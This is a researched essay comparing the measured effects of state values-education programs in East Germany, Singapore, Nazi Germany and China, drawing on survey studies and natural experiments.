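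In October 1989, the FDJ's own leaders tried to warn the Politburo of a rapid loss of trust in the party. Eberhard Aurich, the head of the organization, published their paper in full thirty years later with his own notes, as *Einschätzung der politischen Lage unter der Jugend der DDR* (Aurich, Poßner and Schulz, 1989). Honecker called it the FDJ's greatest attack on the leadership since 1949, and the Politburo didn't discuss it. Even this paper repeated the false claim that 750,000 people had attended the FDJ's rally that spring, which Aurich corrects to 250,000 in his notes. He also says that he and his colleagues no longer mentioned "communist education", which was still the official goal in the party program.

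A government that runs a values program needs to know whether the program is working. East Germany funded good measurements, but it punished people who reported unfavorable results and let nobody publish them.

### How candid were the answers?

Young people filled in the institute's questionnaires anonymously and in groups, but many must have wondered who would read them. In 1984, 56 percent of young workers who held an FDJ post said they were fully convinced that socialism was advancing, compared with 31 percent of those outside the FDJ. Perhaps believers volunteered for posts, or people with posts answered more carefully.

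The surveys can't rule out that caution may have distorted the trend as well. If people became less afraid after 1985, part of the collapse in reported belief would come from more honest answers. The figures for the 1970s would then be too high, and the real drift would have been slower and started earlier than it appears.

Several things suggest the answers were not just recitation. Apprentices were rude about the FDJ in 1987, when the state was still firmly in control. The institute also asked risky questions. *Attitude of Young People to Social Questions and the FDJ 1989* (Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung), according to its description, asked young people whether the Berlin Wall was necessary and how attached they felt to West Germany. And people who merely give the approved answer should give it to every question, but even in 1986 only about a quarter of apprentices identified strongly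 with the ruling party, while nearly half felt strongly attached to the country.

In *Zur staatsbürgerlichen Identität und ihren Merkmalen im Bewußtsein Jugendlicher*, Müller (1989) examined the reasons for that attachment. Early in 1989 he asked nearly 500 Leipzig pupils aged about fourteen to sixteen whether they felt they were East German citizens, and 86 percent said they did, at least to some extent. When asked why, they named family and friends (87 percent), a secure career (77 percent) and home (75 percent) far more often than the socialist order (41 percent) or friendship with the Soviet Union (24 percent), so the 86 percent figure was a poor measure of belief in socialism.

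The best check on the answers came when researchers questioned some of the same people again after the state had disappeared and nobody had a reason to flatter it.

### What lasted after 1990

The Saxon Longitudinal Study began in 1987 with eighth-grade pupils born in 1972 and 1973. Peter Förster, who co-wrote the 1985 report, kept it going after the institute closed. The pupils had lost faith in socialism year by year, but *Warum viele junge Ostdeutsche den Kapitalismus wieder loswerden wollen* (Förster, 2006) reports that almost all of them stayed confident of a secure future in East Germany until 1989. At the end of school, each of them knew which job or training place came next.

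In 2008 Förster asked nearly 400 East Germans, by then about 36, who had been surveyed at sixteen in spring 1989, what they thought of the old state. About a third agreed that life there had been a "lifelong prison", much the same share as in 1994. Almost two thirds said they had been glad to be East German citizens. Förster (2009), in *»Unrechtsstaat! Diktatur!! lebenslanger Knast!!!«*, compared these answers with the ones they had given in 1989. In every survey from 1994 to 2008, those who had identified strongly with East Germany at sixteen were less likely to call it a prison.

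The sixteen-year-olds' answers predicted their opinions nineteen years later, which should not have happened if they had only been writing what their teachers wanted. So the answers reflected real differences in attitude, though the students may all have exaggerated their loyalty.

Later experience also affected the group's views of East Germany. About 70 percent had been unemployed at least once since 1990, and those who had been out of work for a year or more judged East Germany more kindly, as did those who feared for their livelihood or their children's future. Most participants did not want the old political system back, but a large majority thought socialism was a good idea badly carried out. Förster's data are more useful than his commentary, because he is openly hostile to capitalism and a foundation close to Germany's Left Party published his analysis.

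*Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, measured a narrower value, support for state welfare, across all of Germany. It used a large household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide for people who were unemployed, sick, old or in need of care, with answers ranging from only the state to only private forces. East Germans favored the state much more than West Germans did. They were also poorer and had more to gain from state support, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for income and other circumstances.

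The gap narrowed between the two surveys, and from its pace Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that East and West Germans would hold the same views after 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the narrowing to younger people replacing older ones and two thirds to people changing their minds. The estimate relies heavily on five years of change and assumes that the pace would hold. Still, apprentices in the Leipzig surveys lost nearly all their confidence in socialism's victory in four years, while the expectation that the state should look after people was on course to last for decades.

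Atheism also lasted, even after unification. According to Förster and Roski, about two thirds of apprentices and young workers called themselves convinced atheists throughout the 1970s and early 1980s, and 65 percent of apprentices still did in 1989, when almost every political belief had collapsed. In a 2008 international survey, which Tom Smith analyzed in *Beliefs about God across Time and Countries* (2012), 52 percent of eastern Germans said they did not believe in God, the highest share of any population in the study.

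The government put heavy pressure on churchgoers in the 1950s, and by the 1980s many pupils had parents who had grown up without religion. These families no longer needed teachers to pass on atheism. Shortages in the shops also didn't discredit atheism, because it had not included a promise of prosperity.

### Schooling or daily life?

East German children learned socialism in class and lived under it everywhere else, so survey differences between them and West Germans don't by themselves show that schooling had an effect. Civics lessons taught much the same doctrine in 1988 as in 1985, yet belief in it collapsed. The syllabus was mostly not the cause of that rapid fall, or of the rapid rise in the early 1970s.

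Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also found that the preference for state provision was stronger among older East Germans. The oldest had finished school before East Germany existed, some of them under the Nazis, so they can't have learned this preference in East German civics classes. Decades of living with guaranteed jobs and state pensions are a better explanation. This explanation also fits the Soviet emigrants who disliked the regime but wanted to keep its free health care.

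Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Paolo Masella isolated the effect of schooling more directly in *Long-Lasting Effects of Socialist Education* (2016). Because of the cut-off date for starting school, East German children born a few weeks apart had spent different numbers of years in socialist classrooms when the system ended. An extra year made them less likely to earn a university degree and harmed some men's later careers. The Polish reform study similarly found that children who received less indoctrination did better. Both studies measured careers rather than beliefs.

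Television provided another natural experiment. People around Dresden and in the far northeast could not receive West German broadcasts, although their children had the same lessons as children elsewhere in East Germany. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference in *Opium for the Masses* (2009), with survey data that the Leipzig institute had gathered in 1988 and 1989. They found that access to Western programs made people more satisfied with life in East Germany and more favorable to its government, probably because the programs were entertaining. Many officials had assumed instead that the programs undermined socialist education.

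The lessons may still have had an effect, but nobody could compare East German children who took civics with similar children who didn't, since the state taught it to all of them. Förster's subjects may owe some of their later sympathy for socialist ideals to school, and some to parents, secure childhoods or unemployment after 1990. The lessons probably worked best when daily life supported them. A pupil who heard in class that the state guaranteed everyone a job could see that her parents and neighbors all had one, but she could also see from the cars that socialism wasn't overtaking the West, as her lessons claimed.

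## Singapore's Religious Knowledge program, 1984 to 1989

In 1982 the government of Singapore, a secular state, decided that it needed religion to raise good citizens, which East Germany's schools had tried to do without religion. From 1984 pupils in upper secondary school, aged about fifteen and sixteen, had to study one religion or Confucian ethics for its moral teaching. In October 1989 the government announced that it would end this requirement. By then it worried that religious groups were competing too hard for followers, and that the course made the state look biased.

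### Fear of the West

When Singapore became independent in 1965, about three quarters of its people were Chinese, 15 percent Malay and 7 percent Indian. It had seen deadly religious and ethnic riots in 1950 and 1964. The government concentrated at first on jobs and housing. Foreign companies brought many of the jobs, and parents increasingly chose English-language schools. *Moral education in a plural society* (Gopinathan, 1980) describes officials' fear that this would produce "rootless Singaporeans". Their favorite symbol was the long-haired hippie. Crime, drug use and divorce also became more visible, although *The Religious Factor in Singapore* (Hill) notes that the rates may have been low by international standards.

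Two official reports in 1979 turned this worry into policy. Goh Keng Swee, the deputy prime minister, led the first, which was mainly about language teaching but included a warning that people given a secular education in a foreign language could lose their traditional values. The prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, added an open letter. *Education for Living* (Chia, 2010) quotes his demand that no child leave school without having the "soft-ware" of his culture "programmed into his sub-conscious".

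The second report, by a committee of parliamentarians under Ong Teng Cheong, found the existing moral lessons ineffective. Primary schools taught Education for Living in each pupil's mother tongue, and many of its lessons had turned into language lessons. The lessons also divided classes by race. The committee thought Christian mission schools did better because their teachers had strong religious backgrounds. But mission schools were in great demand, so they may simply have attracted more ambitious families.

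Goh, who had attended one himself, used similar evidence. He said that none of his classmates had gone to jail for criminal breach of trust, and that a school never had more Mercedes cars outside it than during its old boys' dinner. He hoped religious study would save Singapore from becoming "a nation of thieves".

Officials received two opposing reports in January 1982, according to Singapore's National Library Board. Robert Balhetchet, the Catholic priest who directed the moral education program, argued that religion and moral education were separate matters. Two education officials argued for teaching religion, and Goh agreed. That March, several members of parliament warned that the plan could lead to conversions and upset racial and religious tolerance (Musa, 2017, *Engaging Religion with Pragmatism*).

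### What pupils studied, and who taught them

Pupils chose from Bible Knowledge, Buddhist Studies, Hindu Studies, Islamic Religious Knowledge, Sikh Studies and Confucian Ethics. Their parents had to consent to the choice, and could ask the ministry for an exemption. Most schools taught the subject for three periods a week. Pupils could take an examination in it that counted toward entry to pre-university courses.

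The ministry had also planned a World Religions option but dropped it, saying the syllabus was too hard to write. It was the only option that would have taught pupils about one another's religions. Taoism was never on the list, though in 1980 it had more followers than any other religion.

Confucian Ethics was Lee Kuan Yew's idea. Goh had left it out because he considered Confucianism a secular system, but he added it in February 1982 for Chinese pupils who weren't religious. It received a disproportionate share of the money and attention. The government brought in Confucian scholars from Taiwan and from American universities including Harvard and Yale, and tried the subject in a few dozen schools before offering it everywhere in 1986.

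The government wanted pupils to study religion "like studying Shakespeare". Teachers could not preach, lead prayers or meditation, or bring religious objects into class. The ministry also controlled the content closely. *Religious Harmony in Singapore* (Louis 1998) describes how the Singapore Buddhist Federation commissioned a textbook from a Sinhalese scholar-monk, but officials rejected it as impractical and too weak on "desirable national values". A government institute then wrote its own textbook, which presented Buddhism as a source of self-reliance, tolerance and compassion, and treated its rituals negatively. This reinterpretation by a ministry resembled the commentaries on Japan's Imperial Rescript.

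Finding teachers was harder. The ministry wanted volunteers, who did not have to belong to the religion they taught, and it promised to keep out members of sects eager to convert people. But too few teachers were qualified, and many Chinese Christians objected to teaching Buddhist Studies or Confucian Ethics, so the ministry turned to the Buddhist Federation, a Protestant theological college and the Islamic Religious Council to supply and train teachers. Singapore had also run short of teachers when it first tried religious classes in the late 1950s.

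### What pupils chose

Lee Kuan Yew had expected most Chinese parents to prefer Confucianism to Buddhism for their children. In 1989, however, 44 percent of pupils took Buddhist Studies, 21 percent Bible Knowledge and only 18 percent Confucian Ethics.

Louis gives these figures as shares of Chinese pupils, while Hill gives those for Buddhist Studies and Confucian Ethics as shares of all third-year secondary pupils. Hill's reading makes more sense, because the three figures add up to 83 percent and the other 17 percent is about what the Islamic, Hindu and Sikh options would attract in a country where Malays and Indians made up a little over a fifth of the population. If the figures covered only Chinese pupils, it is hard to see which options the other 17 percent would have taken. Even on Hill's reading, only about a quarter of Chinese pupils chose Confucian Ethics.

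Hill attributes the low figure to competition for marks. Pupils thought Confucian Ethics was harder to learn and would take time from subjects that mattered more to them. The government had made Religious Knowledge examinable so that people would take it seriously, and pupils responded by picking the option they thought would take the least study.

### From a list of options to a contest for followers

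Mei, a hypothetical fifteen-year-old, comes from a family that prays at a temple that mixes Buddhist and Taoist customs. She has never had to say which religion is hers. Her school gives her a form with six subjects, and since Taoism isn't one of them, she ticks Buddhist Studies.

Mei's textbook makes her grandmother's incense and offerings look like superstition. Her teacher, who trained with a Buddhist association, follows the rules and never preaches. Her best friend has chosen Bible Knowledge and invites her to a church youth group after school. The Buddhist association notices that it is losing teenagers to churches and starts a youth group too. Two years later, Mei has learned nothing about Islam or Hinduism. She now calls herself a Buddhist and sees Christians as people trying to convert her.

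The ministry banned preaching in lessons, but most of the competition between religions took place outside them and broke no rule. The list of options encouraged this competition because pupils had to choose one religion from it, and because it suggested that the state approved of some religions and not others. Kuah (1998) argues in *Maintaining ethno-religious harmony in Singapore* that this recognition encouraged the main religions to raise their public profile. Buddhists and Hindus felt they had to respond to Christian evangelists, and some Muslims felt threatened by revivalists within Islam.

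In the second half of the 1980s, the government's Internal Security Department collected complaints about aggressive preaching. Christian students had tried to convert classmates who were depressed after failing university examinations, and some doctors had tried to convert dying patients. In August 1986, Hindus found posters for a Christian seminar at the entrance to their temple.

The course was supposed to help pupils appreciate the religions that had shaped Singapore. If it made them keener on their own religion and warier of others, it backfired. It might still have made them more honest, which was Goh's main aim.

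### Did the course cause the revival?

In August 1987 the Ministry of Community Development commissioned three academics at the National University of Singapore to study religious change. In six reports, they found that about 60 percent of Christians were converts, and that converts tended to be young, English-educated and of higher status. The charismatic churches were growing fastest. The researchers found that feeling rootless, which Lee Kuan Yew suspected was a result of rapid rehousing, was not an important factor in conversion to Christianity. Many young Chinese saw Taoism as unsystematic, and Christianity as rational and modern.

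The researchers thought the course had helped spread Buddhism and might have encouraged conversion to Christianity. The table shows each religion's percentage of the population, using figures from Louis.

| Religion | 1980 | 1990 | Offered in the course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taoism | 30.0 | 22.4 | No |
| Buddhism | 26.7 | 31.1 | Yes |
| Islam | 16.2 | 15.4 | Yes |
| Christianity | 9.9 | 12.5 | Yes |
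| Hinduism | 3.6 | 3.7 | Yes |
| No religion | 13.1 | 14.3 | – |

The one large religion that the course left out lost a quarter of its share, but this is weaker evidence against the course than it first appears. The course included Islam and Hinduism, and their shares hardly changed. It also could not have directly affected most adults. The first pupils were about fifteen in 1984, so almost nobody over twenty had taken it by 1989.

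The course can't have started the revival. Kuah dates the Islamic, Hindu and Buddhist movements from the late 1970s, several years before the first lesson. The government's 1989 White Paper on religious harmony, reproduced by the United Nations (1991), attributes the trend to a worldwide revival whose causes "lie beyond Singapore". Similar revivals in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Middle East, where Singapore's syllabus had no influence, support this explanation, though it was also convenient for a government that had made religious study compulsory in 1984.

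It is harder to tell whether the course added to the revival. Conversion to Christianity was most common between the ages of fourteen and nineteen, when pupils took Religious Knowledge. The lessons might have led some of them to convert, but Hill suggests that teenagers who were already converting found Bible Knowledge more relevant, in which case conversion affected their choice of course. He also says the conversion figures that alarmed the government were somewhat inflated.

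The trend continued after the lessons stopped being compulsory. The Singapore Department of Statistics counted 650,000 adult Buddhists in 1990 and 1.1 million in 2000, while the number of Taoists fell by about half. Former pupils may have contributed to this growth, but it suggests that Buddhism could gain followers from Taoism without compulsory lessons.

A better test would compare people who reached the third year of secondary school just before 1984 with those who reached it just after, as economists did with school reforms in Poland. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The course most likely added somewhat to a revival already under way, mainly by giving Buddhism a modern form and official approval. It may have affected rivalry more than conversion, because religious leaders could react to the state's list of options even if few pupils changed their religion.

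### Why compulsion ended

The study reached the public in early February 1989, during a debate about religion and politics. Hinduism Today's *Singapore Seeks To Define its Religious Future* (1989) reports that some people wanted more religious education in schools. The ministry began a review in March. The education minister, Tony Tan, suggested three options: bringing back civics, replacing the six subjects with one on world religions, or making Religious Knowledge optional and moving it outside school hours. Officials consulted parents, teachers, principals and religious leaders.

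On 6 October Tan told parliament that Religious Knowledge would no longer be compulsory. He cited "a new fervour in the propagation of religious beliefs" and said the state had to be seen as scrupulously neutral. The subject became optional and moved outside school hours, and after 1994 it no longer counted toward pre-university entry. The Straits Times reported that Tay Eng Soon, another education minister, said the government had been wrong to make it compulsory.

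Some scholars think the government had other reasons for dropping the course. The sociologist Joseph Tamney suggested that it did so partly because so few pupils chose Confucian Ethics. Hill adds that promoting Confucianism during a campaign to speak Mandarin had made Malays and Indians feel insecure. The government had also become more afraid of religion as a political force. In 1987 it arrested 22 people, including Catholic activists, over an alleged Marxist plot. In 1990 it passed a law that let it restrain religious leaders who caused ill feeling between faiths or mixed religion with politics.

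Tan's explanation fits the timing best, because the review began a month after the study came out, but the timing doesn't rule out the other explanations. If Confucian Ethics had attracted most Chinese pupils, ministers would have had a stronger reason to keep the course and repair it.

### The next set of values

The government still wanted schools to teach values, so it looked for a set that belonged to no religion. In 1991 it published a White Paper on Shared Values, which listed five:

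- nation before community and society above self
- the family as the basic unit of society
- regard and community support for the individual
- consensus instead of contention
- racial and religious harmony

Hill sees in them the same concern as in the Confucian project, to protect social virtues from Western individualism. In 1992 schools began teaching them in a new subject, Civics and Moral Education. These are the main programs in a sequence that the National Library Board's *Values education in Singapore* traces in full.

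| Start | Program | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Ethics | Good habits and civic awareness |
| 1967 | Civics | Character, citizenship and love of country |
| 1974 | Education for Living | Nation-building, with the best of East and West |
| 1981 | Good Citizen; Being and Becoming | Personal behavior, social responsibility and loyalty |
| 1984 | Religious Knowledge | Morality through religion or Confucian ethics |
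| 1992 | Civics and Moral Education | The Shared Values |
| 1997 | National Education | Singaporean identity and the country's vulnerability |
| 2014 | Character and Citizenship Education | Personal and civic values for a changing world |

A child born in 1969 could have taken Education for Living at seven, Being and Becoming at thirteen and Religious Knowledge at fifteen. Most of the virtues these programs taught stayed the same, including honesty, loyalty, care for one's family and tolerance. In 1979 the Ong committee recommended scrapping two programs while calling their objectives "appropriate and relevant". The government changed its mind more often about where these virtues should come from. In 1974 it treated Western traditions partly as a model, but five years later it saw them mainly as a danger. During the 1980s it went from seeing religion as a remedy to seeing it as a risk.

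These revisions make drift hard to measure. If thirty-year-olds in 1999 cared less about consensus than the Shared Values required, they might have abandoned what they learned at school, or school might never have taught them to value consensus, because the government published the Shared Values when they were 22.

### A quick correction after slow warnings

Singapore's government stopped requiring the course eight months after it published the study, whereas East Germany's leaders kept their surveys secret and refused to discuss the warnings. Singapore's government was better placed to respond, partly because university researchers carried out the study and the ministry that paid for it did not run the course. Admitting the mistake was also easier because the ruling party based its claim to govern on prosperity and order, so it could drop a five-year-old school subject without giving up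 anything essential. East Germany's leaders justified their rule by socialism, which made it harder for them to admit that young people had stopped believing in it.

Singapore's ministers had been slower to respond to warnings before the course began. Gopinathan had pointed out in December 1979 that nobody was considering comparative religion, or asking whether separate religious subjects suited a country with many faiths. Members of parliament had predicted the trouble over conversion more than seven years before the government acted on it.

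The reversal also came before anyone had found out whether the course achieved its original purpose. The commissioned reports covered religious change, not honesty. The course's effect on pupils' morals was still largely unstudied a generation later, when a university student's study, Lee (2015), *探讨新加坡1980年代《宗教知识》的有效性*, examined Buddhist Studies as a test case.

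## Nazi schooling and China's textbook reform: programs with measured effects

Economists have measured the beliefs of former pupils of two other programs, in Nazi Germany and in China, and both programs had some of the effect their makers wanted. Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still unusually antisemitic in 1996 and 2006. In China, students who had used new politics textbooks trusted their government more than those who had used the old ones.

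### What Nazi schools and the Hitler Youth taught

After 1933, German teachers had to use every subject, not just biology, to convince children that race was important and that Jews were inferior. One arithmetic book described Jews as aliens and had pupils calculate what percentage of the population was Jewish. The answer was under 1 percent, so many of these pupils must have known few or no Jews.

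The lessons continued after school in the Hitler Youth, which became compulsory in the later 1930s. Racial ideology took up 45 of the 105 pages in its official training handbook. Children's books, films and radio programs carried the same message. Alfons Heck, who rose to a high rank in the Hitler Youth, recalled that he and other five- and six-year-olds swallowed their daily nationalism "as naturally as our morning milk".

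### Antisemitism fifty years later

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, by the economists Voigtländer and Voth (2015), uses a national survey that included seven questions about Jews in 1996 and again in 2006. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 7 to say, for example, whether Jews should have equal rights and how they would feel about a Jewish neighbor. The researchers kept only respondents with German parents and grandparents, about 5,300 of whom lived in the 264 towns and cities they studied.

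They averaged the seven answers into a broad measure of antisemitism. They also counted "committed" antisemites, who gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly to blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for money.

About 4 percent of all respondents were committed antisemites. Among people born in the 1930s the share was about 10 percent, more than double the share among those born in the decade before or the decade after. Adjusted for education, sex and some other differences, the 1930s group's share was 5.8 percentage points higher than everyone else's, which was 3.6 percent. The gap narrows to 3.9 points when the comparison includes only people born before 1950, because Germans born since then are less antisemitic in general.

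Aging can't explain such a sudden peak, and dishonest answers are unlikely to. Open antisemitism is socially unacceptable in modern Germany, so people of every age had reason to hide it, and the true shares are probably higher than reported.

People born in the 1920s spent more years in Nazi schools than those born in the 1930s, yet men born in the 1920s were no more likely than other Germans to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because the most antisemitic of these men had died before the survey. Many of the most fanatical young Nazis volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, and fewer men born in the 1920s survived to answer the survey in places with more antisemitic activity. Women born in the 1920s were more likely to be committed antisemites, which supports this explanation. On the broad measure, both men and women born in that decade score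 higher.

A child born in 1939 was six when the war ended and had barely started school. Voigtländer and Voth cite research showing that even preschool children favor their own group and dislike others. Nazi indoctrination could therefore have affected children that young, but it would have had to come more from parents, youth leaders or picture books than from teachers. Their main results group people by decade of birth, so they don't show whether the youngest were as antisemitic as those who had spent several years in Nazi schools.

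### Where the lessons worked best

From the 1890s, parties whose whole program was hostility to Jews ran in German national elections. They never won many votes nationally but took more than 40 percent in some districts. Voigtländer and Voth matched the parties' average results from 1890 to 1912 with the towns in the modern survey. A little over 2 percent of respondents were committed antisemites in the third of places where these parties had done worst, compared with nearly 8 percent in the third where they had done best.

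This shows that local prejudice can last a century, but it doesn't show that schools had anything to do with it. The researchers therefore checked whether the gap between people born in the 1930s and everyone else was wider in the places with a history of antisemitic voting. It was. If v is the percentage of votes that antisemitic parties won before 1914, their estimate of the gap, in percentage points, is

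gap = 4.3 + 0.4 × v

In districts where the parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were 4.3 percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Where the parties had won 10 percent of the vote, the gap was 8.3 points, so growing up under the Nazis had about twice the effect there.

Schools taught the same doctrine everywhere, so the difference must come from what else surrounded the child. Voigtländer and Voth point to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept new claims more readily when they match what one already believes. But a ten-year-old has few settled beliefs, so what may have mattered more is whether his parents and neighbors repeated his teacher's claims or doubted them, which varied by town. A former member of the Hitler Youth wrote that his generation "never had a chance" unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and few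 were. Under either explanation, the program strengthened existing prejudice.

Voth went further in an interview with Sokol (2015), saying that indoctrination has to be compatible with "something people already believe". His own figures don't quite support this. The program had a considerable effect even where the antisemitic parties had won no votes, since a gap of 4.3 points is large when only 3.6 percent of other Germans were committed antisemites. The formula treats places where no antisemitic party stood as if the parties had won no votes there, and some of those places may have had many antisemites with nobody to vote for. But the results were very similar when the researchers left those places out.

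Antisemitic towns might also have received more propaganda. To test this, Voigtländer and Voth collected figures on radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi Party members per person in each town. None of these predicted how much more antisemitic the 1930s group was. By elimination, schools and youth organizations, which reached children everywhere, are the most likely source of the general effect. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers had no comparison group of German children who stayed out of Nazi schools. Teachers in antisemitic towns may also have taught the racial lessons more enthusiastically, which party membership would only partly reflect.

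The survey recorded where people lived in 1996 or 2006, not where they grew up, and millions of Germans had moved. This probably blurred the local pattern, so the real one may be stronger.

The effect also reached people who never attended a Nazi school. In towns where the 1930s group was especially extreme, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more antisemitic than the old election results would predict. An earlier paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), found evidence that parents passed such attitudes on to their children.

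Around nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites when surveyed, so the program largely failed by the regime's own standard. By then, they had spent fifty or sixty years in states that officially condemned what they had learned as children. The surveys can't show how many more of them were antisemitic in 1945.

### China's new politics textbooks

China's program was much milder, and the way it started allows a better comparison. In 2004 the State Council, the country's highest administrative body, called the moral education of the young an "important and urgent strategic task". New politics textbooks for senior high schools followed. From government documents and the books themselves, Cantoni and colleagues identified five things the government wanted students to absorb:

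- trust in a government that acts according to law
- support for "socialist democracy", in which citizens take part in politics under the Communist Party's leadership
- doubt about markets without state control
- a national identity that includes the ethnic minorities as well as the Han majority
- concern for the environment

The word "democracy" appeared 11 times in the old textbooks and 282 times in the new ones, while "market economy" dropped from 208 mentions to 67. A new section taught that political participation was orderly under the party's leadership and disorderly without it.

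The provinces switched to the new books in different years. In each province, only pupils entering senior high school got them, so those a year ahead finished with the old ones. Henan introduced the new books for pupils entering in 2008, and Sichuan for those entering in 2010. Suppose a survey found that these percentages of students trusted the government (the numbers are invented).

| Province | Entered in 2007 | Entered in 2008 | Change |
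|---|---|---|---|
| Henan | 60 (old books) | 72 (new books) | +12 |
| Sichuan | 55 (old books) | 58 (old books) | +3 |

In Sichuan both groups used the old books, so the 3-point rise must come from something else, such as being a year younger. Henan had the same age gap, so 3 points of its 12-point rise probably have the same cause, and the other 9 are the effect of the new books. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares only changes, so any lasting difference between the two provinces doesn't affect the result.

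The comparison assumes that trust would have changed equally in both provinces without the new books. That could be wrong, because richer provinces tended to introduce the books earlier. But Cantoni and colleagues got much the same results after allowing for each province's income and school spending. Attitudes also weren't moving in the government's direction before the new books arrived, but jumped that way with the first pupils to use them.

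### Which attitudes moved

In spring 2013 the researchers emailed every undergraduate at Peking University, and 18.6 percent completed the survey. About 94 percent of respondents identified the textbook cover expected for their province and year of entry. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the new textbooks moved students' answers in the direction the government wanted. A change of 0.25 would move a student from the median to about the 60th percentile.

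| Attitude or behavior | Change | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government institutions | 0.25 | Yes |
| Seeing China as democratic | 0.21 | Yes |
| Skepticism about free markets | 0.19 | Yes |
| Seeing officials as public-spirited and bribery as less common | 0.16 | Yes |
| Doubting ordinary people's political judgment | 0.16 | Borderline |
| Feeling Chinese more than a citizen of the world | 0.07 | No |
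| Shared identity with ethnic minorities | 0.06 | No |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | No |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | 0.21 | Yes |
| Political activity, such as voting | 0.08 | No |

The textbooks raised trust in the government, as intended, but did not change trust in banks, foreign investors, charities or people in general.

Concern for the environment seems, if anything, to have fallen. The new books mentioned "environmental protection" only four times, and Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw a conflict with economic growth, which the government also wanted. One of the questions also left little room for improvement, since 93 percent of students said they would give up some income to protect the environment. But a shortage of text can't explain why identity barely changed, because mentions of "homeland" rose from one to 51.

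The researchers measured how persuasive the textbooks were by dividing their effect by the share of students who would not have held the view anyway. This persuasion rate was 38 percent for trust in the central government, and the median across all questions was 8 percent. An earlier study estimated Fox News's persuasion rate among voters at roughly 3 to 8 percent.

*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024; revised August 2026) reanalyzed the survey with newer methods for reforms that start at different times. In the provinces that switched in 2007 and 2008, between 53 and 64 percent of students would have trusted the central government with either set of books, and 14 to 21 percent did not trust it even after the new ones. The remaining 15 to 29 percent trusted it because of the new books. These figures assume that the new books made no student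 lose trust. The paper confirms the original findings on trust, and most of its persuasion rates are higher than the original ones. But it uses the same students' answers, so it can't correct any problem with who responded or how honestly.

### Can the students' answers be trusted?

Students probably weren't just giving their textbook's answers, as they might on an exam. If they had memorized a correct answer, they would have clustered on it. But on a five-point scale of trust in local government, the most common answer was 3 with both the old and new textbooks, while the share of students who chose 4 rose by almost 12 percentage points with the new ones. Many students were also openly critical, and 65 percent rated local government at 3 or lower.

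The new books may have taught students what was safe to say without changing what they believed. Caution would distort this comparison only if the new books made students more cautious than the old ones had. Cantoni and colleagues found that the effect was no larger among cautious students, those who dislike taking risks. The drop in investment also suggests that the students changed their behavior as well as their stated views, though they reported their own investments and few undergraduates own stocks.

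Peking University admits some of the best students in the country, who presumably learned their textbooks better than most, so the effect could look larger than it was nationally. Its students also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which could make the effect look smaller. Because the response rate was low, the researchers sent a team to the dormitories with a paper version of the survey for students who hadn't answered the first time. Of the 446 they approached, 347 took part. The results for trust and markets were similar, but the finding that the new books made students doubt ordinary people's judgment was not replicated.

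### Later studies

The respondents had left school at most four years before the survey, some less than a year before. The effects were about as large among those who had been out of school longer as among the most recent leavers, so there was no sign of early fading.

Li, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Curriculum, Political Participation, and Career Choice*, used a national survey of college students and found that the new curriculum made students 14 percent more likely to join the Communist Party and 15 percent more likely to get a state-sector job after graduation. The Peking University survey had also shown higher party membership, by about a tenth, but its sample was too small to rule out chance.

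These results address the worry about an elite sample and extend the evidence to people's first jobs. They are weaker evidence about belief, because party membership helps a career in the state sector and an ambitious student may join without caring about socialism. But a student may also want a state job because they have learned to distrust markets.

In 1997, Taiwan's junior high schools introduced textbooks with a new perspective on Taiwan's history. *Curriculum and National Identity* (Chen, Lin and Yang, 2022) compared pupils who entered just before and just after the change. Those with the new books were more likely to call themselves only Taiwanese, rather than both Taiwanese and Chinese. The effect was larger in neighborhoods where fewer people already felt Taiwanese, the reverse of the German pattern, in which prior agreement helped.

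The two findings are compatible if a program can persuade only people who don't yet agree. If a textbook persuaded a quarter of the pupils who didn't yet feel Taiwanese, it would add 5 percentage points where 80 percent already did, and 15 where 40 percent did. In Germany, committed antisemites were a small minority almost everywhere, so even the most prejudiced towns had many people left to convert, and sympathetic surroundings could make converting them easier.

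### Textbooks under Xi Jinping

The government has made further attempts to shape students' values since it issued the textbooks that Cantoni and colleagues studied. Between 2017 and 2019, according to *China's School Textbook Replacement and Curriculum Reform in the New Era*, the education ministry replaced local editions of textbooks with its own nationwide. In September 2021 it added party leader Xi Jinping's political ideas to the curriculum from primary school to graduate programs. Teng and Chen (2021) quote an official notice telling primary school teachers to "plant the seeds of loving the party". A Patriotic Education Law followed on 1 January 2024, which *Legislating Ideological Unity in China* describes as the culmination of Xi's campaign for ideological unity.

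The approach to teaching also changed. *From Teachers to Preachers* compares policy documents from Xi's period with those of his predecessor, Hu Jintao. Hu's government tried to fix weak political education with better teaching methods and books, while Xi's puts more emphasis on teachers' political loyalty.

No published study seems to have measured how the Xi Jinping Thought textbooks affect pupils' beliefs. Researchers have instead studied the textbooks' contents, as in *The Representation of Xi Jinping in Chinese High School Ideology and Politics Textbooks* by Li, Boonwann and Chansanam. Measuring the effect is harder than it was for the earlier reform, because the ministry introduced Xi's ideas nationwide at the start of one school year, leaving no provinces for comparison. Pupils who started school after 2021 also differ from older ones because they were small children during the pandemic.

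Existing surveys give only a rough picture of belief under Xi. The Government of Canada's *Changing ideological influence in China* reports that party officials embrace socialism, students hold a wider range of views, and peasants find the official ideology remote and irrelevant.

### The conditions for success

Many people in Germany and China already agreed with what the two programs taught. Antisemitism had been a force in German politics for half a century before 1933, and most of the Chinese students would have trusted the central government without the new textbooks. Nobody has measured a comparable success for a program that contradicted what most parents believed.

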